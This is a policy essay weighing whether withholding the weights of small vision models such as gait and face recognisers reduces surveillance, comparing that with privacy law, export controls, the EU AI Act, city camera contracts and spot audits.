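Withholding a model has to prevent both rebuilding and copying. Expensive training or scarce data can be enough to hinder rebuilding. To prevent copying, the developer must share the weights with few recipients and ship no product that contains them, because one leak or one cracked device is enough to release them. The table applies these conditions to the main examples.

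| Model | Obstacle to rebuilding | Obstacle to copying |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's general image model | Almost none: public data and a few hours on one card | None, since the model is public |
| Person detector | Low: public data and modest computing | Low: many free models and products contain one |
| Face recogniser | Moderate: needs large labelled collections, but copies of withdrawn ones circulate | Low for models in phone apps, higher for those on a vendor's servers |
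| Huang and colleagues' gait recogniser | Fairly high: most recordings belong to other groups | High while few people have the weights |

The gait recogniser comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its training data are hard to replace, and its developers could limit access to a few research groups whose work they know. They would also have to keep the weights out of products, which may be difficult given their ties to Watrix. If Watrix put the model into cameras, its customers would receive the weights without applying for access.

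## What withholding prevents and what it costs

A research group may share its weights only with people it approves, and nobody may leak or rebuild them. Even then, withholding reduces surveillance only if some operator wanted this particular model and has nothing as good to use instead. People who wanted the model for other purposes may also have to do without it.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

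In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people trying to stop them. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves.

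Publishing a new idea helps strong teams that had nearly reached it, publishing code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and publishing weights helps people who cannot afford to train the model. Small vision models are often cheap to train, so publishing their weights mainly saves operators the skill, data and effort that training takes.

Defenders gain from publication if it leads to a remedy they can spread widely. Software companies can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Face recognition is closer to the locks, because it relies on people showing their faces in public, which a software update can't change.

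Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so they offer their analysis as only one input to a decision about publishing.

### Marginal risk and its critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, assess openly released weights by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond existing tools such as closed models and web searches. Their method has six steps: name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what the release adds, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these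 steps and found six incomplete.

The group rated the marginal risk as low for software that searches for security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use them too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can adapt an open image generator to a particular victim. But they thought it generally infeasible to stop these generators from spreading, because they run on a phone or laptop. A release can therefore add considerable risk even when withholding would come too late to help.

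None of the seven studies concerns surveillance, but the steps also work for the gait recogniser from Huang and colleagues. The threat might be a police force following people whose faces are hidden. Police can already follow people by their clothes, but people can avoid this by changing clothes. The new model weakens that defence because it recognises people after a change of clothes much better than earlier methods do, and few people could disguise their walk for long. The main uncertainty is whether the model would work as well on footage from ordinary street cameras.

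Later critics worry about how developers choose the comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, when they assess their own. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Weakening them adds no misuse only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition often fails in surveillance, where a system needs several models. For example, a free person detector makes a gait recogniser more useful, because the system has to find people before it can analyse how they walk.

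How much risk a release appears to add also depends on the baseline. On the Gait3D dataset, Huang and colleagues' model improves greatly on the best method of 2023 but barely on the best of 2024. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers always compare a model with the latest alternatives, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any increase look small by splitting it into smaller steps.

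The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each model adds. For surveillance, the limit might concern the share of a city's residents that cameras can follow without grounds for suspicion. A research group cannot set or monitor such a limit alone.

### A simple model of harm averted

One way to estimate what a gate prevents is to add up its effect on each operator:

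harm averted = Σ H × u × g × (1 − s)

H is the harm an operator could do, and u is the chance that it would use this release if it were public. The chance that the gate stops the operator is g, which has to allow for false applications, leaks and rebuilding. The chance that a stopped operator finds a substitute is s. The numbers below are invented:

| Operator | H | u | Harm at stake (H × u) | g | s | Harm averted | Harm averted if s = 0.3 |
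|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 6.30 |
| Small vendor | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.26 |
| Individual | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 13.2 | | | 0.30 | 7.66 |

With the original values of s, which might suit an ordinary person detector, the gate prevents about 2% of the harm at stake. If the model offers a new capability and s is only 0.3 for everyone, the gate prevents about 58%.

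Better screening hardly changes the first result. Even a perfect gate would avert only 0.44 units of harm, or 3%, because the operators would do the rest with other models. Those 0.44 units are all the harm that full publication adds, and the imperfect gate already prevents about two-thirds of it.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the agency's chance of finding a substitute. Lowering that chance from 99% to 90% would raise the share averted from 2% to 8%. Nobody can measure the chance accurately enough to tell 90% from 99%, so the formula is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it.

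The result also depends on the number of operators. With 100 individuals instead of one, the gate would avert about 9% of the harm at stake. Relatedly, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

### What the model leaves out

In the formula, substitutes are either always available or never available, but substitutes for a withheld capability may appear after only a year. If the harm at stake is the same each year, and the gate averts 58% of it in the first year and 2% in each of the next nine, it averts about 8% over the ten years.

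*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a developer who waits can still publish the model later, whereas releasing the weights cannot be undone. However, NTIA notes that evidence of a model's risks may appear only after release. A temporary hold is therefore most useful if somebody uses the time to test the model, for example on footage from ordinary street cameras.

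The formula also takes other groups' decisions as fixed. Suppose nine other groups could each produce an equivalent model and would publish it with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

s = 1 − (1 − p)⁹

At a p of 50%, s is 99.8%, so one group's refusal achieves almost nothing. If a shared norm reduces p to 5%, s falls to 37%. A single refusal can therefore look pointless even though all ten together would make a large difference.

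For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". But someone has to get the field to follow that rule. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A shared rule might work in gait recognition, where fewer groups have the necessary data, but it would come too late for ordinary person detection.

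A gate can also do harm by making risky work look respectable. An ethics committee might approve a project because its authors promise to screen applicants, when it would otherwise have told them to keep the model private. In the first example, a gated release adds 0.14 units of harm compared with no release. This is less than the 0.44 units from full publication, but the gate causes the increase if the group would otherwise have released nothing. A vendor approved for access could also cite that approval as evidence that its product is ethical.

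### Results that nobody can check

Some of the strongest evidence for open code comes from tools that protect people against face recognition. These tools make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it, so that a recogniser no longer matches it to other pictures of the same person. Papers on these tools report success rates above 90%.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) surveyed thirteen such methods, ten of which had public evaluation code. Only one of the ten evaluations aligned the faces first, as real recognition systems usually do. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or used a rough box around the face, so they tested the protection on a different image from the one a real system would analyse.

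Ten of the thirteen methods also used the same four match thresholds. Researchers had copied these thresholds from project to project since 2021, and none of their papers explained where the values came from. The thresholds were supposed to accept 1% of pairs of different people as matches, but on whole photographs they accepted 2.3% to 5.4%.

These faults made a large difference. Under the usual test, one standard method protected 54.8% of photographs from being matched, but the figure fell to 24.4% when Parlayıcı and colleagues aligned and cropped the same files. In a separate test on the commercial service Face++, the usual procedure indicated 72% protection, but only 13% of the photographs went unmatched. Someone who trusted the published approach could have posted pictures that were much easier to recognise than they thought.

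The group then changed the method to account for alignment, which raised its protection under realistic conditions from 24.4% to 74.6%. Public code thus helped the group find the mistake and build a better defence.

These mistakes were in the evaluation code, so withholding only the protective tools' weights would not have hidden them. A group that restricts access to its model can still publish the scripts that test it. But Parlayıcı and colleagues also had to run seven face recognisers to measure the damage. If the recognisers' developers had withheld the weights, the researchers would have had to rely more on commercial services whose workings they could not inspect.

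Gated access might have been enough for some of this research, but the chance of a refusal grows with each application. If thirteen groups each independently approved four requests in five, a researcher would have only about a 5% chance of getting access to all thirteen methods. The developers would also be choosing their own critics. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire the models they offer through online access, so nobody can repeat the experiments later.

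### Lost uses and weaker defences

Tse and colleagues add that open weights let researchers with little money build on existing work, and let people in developing regions adapt models to local needs and run them without a reliable internet connection. The framework is about large general-purpose models, and it comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open models and has a commercial interest in the subject. Özcan and colleagues, who favour more caution about release, acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic benefits is limited.

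For small vision models, the substitutes that weaken a gate also reduce the benefits lost because of it. If a city can replace a withheld person detector with a free one, a wildlife charity usually can too. Small losses can still add up. Suppose ten small laboratories would each get one unit of benefit from a model, the gate excludes three in ten, and nine in ten of those excluded find a substitute. The loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 units. If one unit of benefit is worth one unit of harm, this is about the same as the harm averted in the first example.

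To check a published result, researchers need the model that produced it. Withholding code and weights can therefore harm science even when free substitutes make it nearly useless against surveillance.

*OpenVeil* gives a rough measure of what defenders lose when they cannot use a particular model. Yang and Hostens developed this tool to hide people in 651 hours of video from calf barns. It uses Grounding DINO, a public detector that finds objects matching a text description, to flag possible people. A second model, based on Meta's DINOv3, then rejects calves and other false alarms. In a test of 731 frames, the system covered all 172 people and put an unnecessary box on an estimated 3.3% of ordinary frames.

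Blurring faces would not have been enough, because a face detector found faces for only 66 of the 172 people. Many were turned away or partly hidden behind the walls of a pen. Looking at every frame would have taken more than 8,000 hours, whereas the reviews that the tool logged took about 2.4 hours.

The second model can only reject the first model's proposals, so the first has to find nearly everyone. Without Grounding DINO, the best alternative that Yang and Hostens tested covered 151 people and left 21 at least partly exposed. This probably overstates Grounding DINO's advantage, because they used its proposals to label the test. They also would not have counted anyone that both the system and the reviewer missed. Still, the detector that helps an operator find people can also help a farm or laboratory hide them in its images.

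Meta requires people to accept its terms before downloading DINOv3. The developers did so, and this mild restriction did not prevent their work. It would have hindered them much more if Meta had rejected their request or taken months to answer.

It is harder to say whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one cyberattack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Surveillance has a similar imbalance, because an operator can update the recogniser on every camera, but people cannot alter photographs of themselves that others have copied.

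### Who gets through the screening

A reviewer can vet strangers by looking for things like a university address or earlier papers, but these checks favour established institutions. A new laboratory in a poorer country may have few publications, and a freelance journalist or a tenants' group opposing face recognition in its building may have none.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that wider scrutiny, including by the groups that a technology harms most, often reveals problems that developers missed. Screening can exclude those groups. It may also admit a university laboratory that works with police or armed forces, because the laboratory has the credentials reviewers look for. Ties between research and surveillance companies do exist, as the gait researchers' links to Watrix show.

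There is little public evidence about which applicants are denied access to gated vision models, so this remains a plausible risk more than a measured effect. Developers could reduce the risk by asking every applicant about funding and clients, accepting references from civil society groups, and publishing how many requests they refuse and why. But the paperwork would still burden smaller applicants more, since a large university can employ someone to handle it.

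### Refusing to contribute

The strongest reply is that researchers may refuse to contribute to surveillance even if their refusal changes little. In a well-known 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Counting only consequences suggests that George should accept, but Williams argued that this ignores George's relationship to his own actions and convictions.

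The law sometimes holds people responsible in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would still hold every company liable.

The comparison is imperfect because all five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, whereas a researcher whose model no operator used has not contributed in the same way. The argument also weakens as the contribution becomes more remote. If publishing a general image model counted as complicity in every later use, making camera lenses might too. The argument applies more strongly to someone who trains a recogniser on surveillance footage while working with a company that sells to the police.

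The simple model helps separate this moral claim from a claim about effectiveness. In the first example, the gate prevents about 83% of the harm that operators would have done with the group's own model, but total harm falls by only 2% of the amount at stake because most of the operators use something else. Someone deciding how to protect the public should use the 2% figure, though a researcher who cares about personal responsibility can reasonably value the 83%.

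Researchers who make the moral claim also have to act consistently with it. A group has not kept out of surveillance if it refuses to share its weights with strangers but sells the same model to a surveillance company, or publishes instructions good enough for any competent operator to rebuild it. If a group publishes an impressive accuracy figure but withholds everything needed to check it, its decision also burdens other researchers. Someone who objects to the work itself can avoid that problem by not doing it.

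## Controls on data, sales and use compared with withholding

An operator with a good model still needs other things, such as photographs to compare faces with, a supplier, a budget or legal permission. Legislators, courts and buyers can restrict each of these, whichever model the operator uses. For example, a law that bans shops from using face recognition on customers applies whether the model was publicly released or withheld.

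| Control | Whom it can stop | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding code and weights | Anyone who cannot rebuild, copy or replace the model | A leaked file appears online |
| Limits trained into a released model | People without the skill or data to retrain it | Rarely, since retraining happens on the user's own computer |
| Privacy law on face data | Companies that courts can reach | Complaints, lawsuits, press reports |
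| Export controls | Companies that sell across borders | Customs checks, company records |
| Limits on live identification | Police and their contractors | Approval records, court cases |
| Cancelling a camera contract | The city that cancels | Residents and auditors check the cameras |

### Limits built into the model

A developer may want to publish a general vision model but make it a poor tool for identifying people. One option is to blur the faces in the training images, so that the model never learns to tell faces apart. Another is to train the finished model to resist later retraining.

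Blurring faces in training images reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, but it may do little to prevent the model from being adapted for face recognition. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a standard collection of photographs and trained image classifiers on it. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. But the classifiers adapted to other tasks as well as those trained on the original photographs did, and these tasks included judging facial attributes. Identifying people is harder than judging attributes, but the result suggests that someone with a labelled face collection could still turn such a model into a recogniser.

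Most tests of resistance to retraining have used language models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed these tests in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of hostile training examples. But when other researchers attack such defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

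The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that removing harmful material before training can protect a model against hostile retraining more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. But Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether a shortage of training data would hold an attacker back. Such a shortage might hinder work on gait recognition, but hardly on face recognition.

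Filtering can also fail when the user supplies the missing information. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model trained without information about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. A vision-language model trained without faces might similarly be able to compare two people if given a picture of each.

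Encryption could impose a stricter limit. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. A developer could distribute an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt its input images. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters. That is too few for large language models but enough for many small vision models. However, the camera would have to contact the developer to have every image encrypted, which defeats the purpose of running the model on the device.

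An operator can also get around all these limits by adding a free face recogniser to the released model.

### Face data and Clearview AI

To name a passer-by, an operator needs a photograph of that person with a name attached. Limits on collecting or keeping such photographs weaken every recogniser that would have used them. Shorter watchlists also reduce false alerts. But these limits do not stop an operator from tracking people without naming them, nor do they stop a stalker who already has pictures of the victim.

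Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of photographs from the web, has been the main test of laws on face data. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that it has collected more than 60 billion images. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million in total. Clearview has largely ignored the European penalties, according to the CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, hopes a criminal case will work better because Clearview's executives could face prison.

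The British case shows how slowly such laws can work. In May 2022, the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. In 2023, a tribunal decided that the Commissioner had no power to do so. A higher tribunal largely sided with the Commissioner in October 2025, ruling that working for foreign police does not put a company beyond the reach of UK law (Information Commissioner's Office, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

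Clearview appealed again. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three questions before the judges at a hearing in October 2026, more than four years after the fine: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign governments exempts that work. These questions bear on whether the Commissioner had the power to issue the fine.

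Clearview AI argues that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. A research group could not threaten the company in this way by withholding a model, because Clearview already has a recogniser, and its photographs are harder to replace than the recogniser.

An American lawsuit has had a clearer effect. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face or fingerprint data, and lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the Act, and a 2022 settlement permanently barred the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Act. Judge Hamilton (2026), writing for a US appeals court in *In re: Clearview AI*, notes that Clearview's customers once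 included private companies such as the department store Macy's, but now include only government agencies and their contractors. The law thus removed a class of customers without changing the technology, but the most powerful customers still have access.

A separate class action shows the limits of suing for money. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the people in its database the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. The deal would have placed no new restrictions on Clearview's business and would have made their compensation depend on its success. In July 2026, the appeals court cancelled the deal because nobody had properly represented the people due to receive the smallest shares. The court did not object to the stake or to the lack of new restrictions.

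The Illinois law has also become less expensive to break. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one payment instead of one per scan, and a court ruled in April 2026 that this also applies to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). If an employer unlawfully scans a worker's face four times a day for 250 days, the worker's maximum claim at the law's lower rate of $1,000 falls from $1 million to $1,000.

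Large companies have changed their practices after such claims, though not always permanently. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Act in 2021, and later that year announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It gave broader reasons, including unclear regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been the deciding factor. By 2026, its parent company, Meta, had put the inactive NameTag software into an app on millions of phones.

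### Export controls

Export controls apply to companies that sell or transfer technology abroad. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department began requiring suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to Hikvision and several Chinese face recognition companies, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Hikvision remained one of the world's largest camera makers. The restriction could make its products harder to build, but did not forbid it to sell them to police in China or anywhere else.

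Publishing a model can exempt it from export controls. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, including 23 in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. If a future list included gait recognition, it would not cover weights that a laboratory had already posted. If the laboratory had published only a paper, its weights would still be controlled, but the method that competitors need to train their own would not.

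US export rules also generally exclude published software and technology, meaning anything the public can get and freely pass on. A gated model whose recipients must keep it private would not count as published, so withholding or gating a model leaves a government able to control its export later. Such controls would achieve little if foreign buyers could get a substitute, and customs officers are unlikely to notice a small file sent over the internet.

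China's draft also treats models on devices differently from models on servers. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft distinguishes transferring a technology from giving customers access to a service. A Chinese company could probably still analyse a foreign police force's pictures on its own servers. Selling cameras with a restricted model inside would be harder, because the company would have to send the weights abroad. In this respect, on-device analysis makes surveillance easier to control.

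But the draft is meant more to protect China than to protect the people whom exported cameras would film. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions that the government would prohibit and 26 that it would restrict. The prohibited items include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. An export rule written for national security can leave ordinary surveillance products unrestricted, even when they would do serious harm abroad.

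### The EU's limits on live identification

The EU's AI Act restricts what police may do with a recogniser. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if four conditions hold at once:

- The system identifies people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement. This includes recognising them by their walk.
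- It does so without significant delay.
- The place is open to the public, even if it is privately owned.
- The police, or someone acting for them, use the system for law enforcement.

There are three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law allowing the exceptions it wants. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

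These rules could prevent mass surveillance that checks every face against a long general watchlist, but they leave large gaps. This ban does not cover an individual with smart glasses or a shop that scans customers on its own behalf to catch thieves, though other parts of the AI Act and data protection law apply to the shop.

Police can also record first and identify people later. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats such searches separately from real-time identification. Adding a short artificial delay would not make a live system lawful, but a search of last week's footage does not count as live. For someone who attended a protest, being identified a week later may be just as harmful.

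Latham & Watkins' *AI Act Update* reports that the EU has extended the deadlines for its rules on high-risk systems, which include those used for later searches. In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, the European digital rights network EDRi had expected the rules on these searches to apply from about mid-2026, and argued that police could not lawfully make such searches until their country had updated its laws. The ban on live identification remains in force.

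There is not yet good evidence of how much surveillance the ban has prevented. The Future of Privacy Forum found that earlier enforcement of data protection law in this area had targeted only private companies, mainly Clearview. The ban requires police to register each system and notify two authorities of each use, which gives outsiders records to check, but a force that ignored the ban entirely would leave none.

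### American cities and Flock Safety

American limits on police cameras come largely from states and cities. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Montana banned continuous face surveillance by state and local agencies in 2023, but neither ban covers federal agents.

Police have found ways around local rules. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had a similar ban, had asked other police forces to run face searches for them. In 2025, it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from Project NOLA's private cameras for two years, although a city ordinance allowed only much narrower use. Reporters discovered these practices partly through police records, and would have had less evidence if officers had matched faces on a private device that kept no log.

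Cities can also stop paying for the cameras. Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock Safety since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). TechCrunch, as summarised by Crow's Nest, reported that at least ten local governments had moved to curb or drop the cameras since the summer. Flock said in 2025 that it served more than 5,000 communities, so even 214 would be only about 4% of them.

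Local decisions about buying surveillance systems have immediate effects. Centers (2026) reports in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock number-plate readers in August and decided not to hire another company. In League City, Texas, voters rejected the cameras. No researcher could have achieved this by withholding a model, because Flock already had its own. But Centers warns that other vendors remain in the market, so a city that only switches vendors may not reduce surveillance much. Substitutes can weaken a boycott in the same way that they weaken withholding.

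Some cities are also trying to prevent future purchases. Crow's Nest reports that Milford, Connecticut, now requires its Board of Alders' approval for any expansion of surveillance. The requirement covers products built with free models, as long as the police must ask before using them.

Central records have also exposed misuse by individual officers. One former Florida deputy is charged with running more than 100 number-plate searches on his wife. Another deputy was charged over 381 unauthorised searches, but prosecutors dropped the charges, so a log does not guarantee punishment. Investigators could still count the searches because a central system had recorded them.

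A camera that appears to be off may still be collecting data. Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that Flock cameras had captured drivers' data while covered with bags.

### Spot audits

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to check what operators do with AI cameras. Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes the system, which Fujii designed for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. It works as follows:

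1. A city runs its AI behind a firewall that an independent body, called the Recorder, controls.
2. Before any result leaves, the operator declares which cameras it comes from, what period it covers and why someone needs it.
3. The Recorder compares this declaration with the legal rules and writes its decision to a record that is hard to alter. It cannot see the footage or the result.
4. Auditors arrive unannounced and compare some of the declarations with what the operator actually released.

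The audit is necessary because the Recorder cannot tell whether a declaration is true. An operator could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage to follow someone else. Fujii wants the expected cost of such a lie to exceed its expected benefit. If auditors check a share *a* of releases and always recognise a lie, a penalty *F* is large enough to deter a misuse worth *B* when:

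a × F > B

If one release in 50 is checked and the misuse is worth $1,000 to the operator, the penalty has to exceed $50,000 to deter it. A fine may not deter a police officer if taxpayers pay it, but Fujii's penalties also include criminal liability.

Fujii acknowledges that an operator who gets around the firewall leaves no record, that the operators might gain influence over the Recorder, and that the system would enforce even discriminatory rules. He has not named an existing institution to act as the Recorder. In an earlier experiment, he put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households nearby. Residents gave positive opinions, but he did not measure whether they changed their behaviour or test whether audits deter misuse.

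On-device analysis makes this kind of inspection harder because each camera may have its own mobile connection or memory card, so the results no longer have to leave through one firewall. Auditors could measure how much data a camera sends without decrypting it, and embeddings of every face would produce noticeably more data than simple counts of people. But watchlist alerts are about as small as counts, and embeddings saved on a memory card produce no network traffic.

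To be more certain, auditors have to examine the software inside the camera. A chip that protects the weights from thieves also keeps auditors out unless the manufacturer helps them. Auditors need to arrive without warning, since an operator who knew they were coming could remotely replace a face recogniser with a harmless people counter.

Auditors could find widespread cheating by inspecting a small random sample of cameras. If an operator had secretly installed face recognition on 1% of 60,000 cameras, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the operator had altered only ten cameras around one mosque, the chance would be about 5%. Random checks are therefore better at detecting mass surveillance than targeted surveillance, unless someone tells the auditors where to look.

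### States and hidden users

The main objection to relying on law is that states can rewrite their own rules and people who use the tools in secret can ignore them. In March 2025, a month after the EU's ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law against events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this breached EU law. In the United States, the Techdirt writers Cushing and Masnick describe ICE's heavy spending on surveillance tools, including Clearview. The Illinois settlement still allows Clearview to serve government agencies.

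Withholding works no better against most national agencies, because they can buy or rebuild a recogniser. A research group's refusal to release code and weights may delay access to an unusual capability, but it cannot take away an agency's funding or permission.

Laws are more effective where one part of the state can restrain another. A court can stop a police force, a city council can refuse to fund one, and EU institutions can sue a national government. These checks are weak in places such as Hong Kong, where the police wrote their own approval rules for face recognition. Where no independent body can intervene, foreign governments can still restrict sales, but this usually works only for products that the state cannot make or buy elsewhere.

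The law can punish a stalker who uses a hidden camera, but only after somebody finds the device. Withholding a new face recogniser adds almost no protection, because free ones are already available. Banning the sale of ready-made covert cameras might stop some stalkers, but not anyone who can connect a small computer to an ordinary camera.

Withholding is easier to justify when a stalker or other hidden user wants something that free models cannot do, such as recognising people by their walk. Someone who cannot obtain or rebuild the model cannot use it, however well they hide the camera, whereas the law offers no comparable way to prevent a use that nobody sees.
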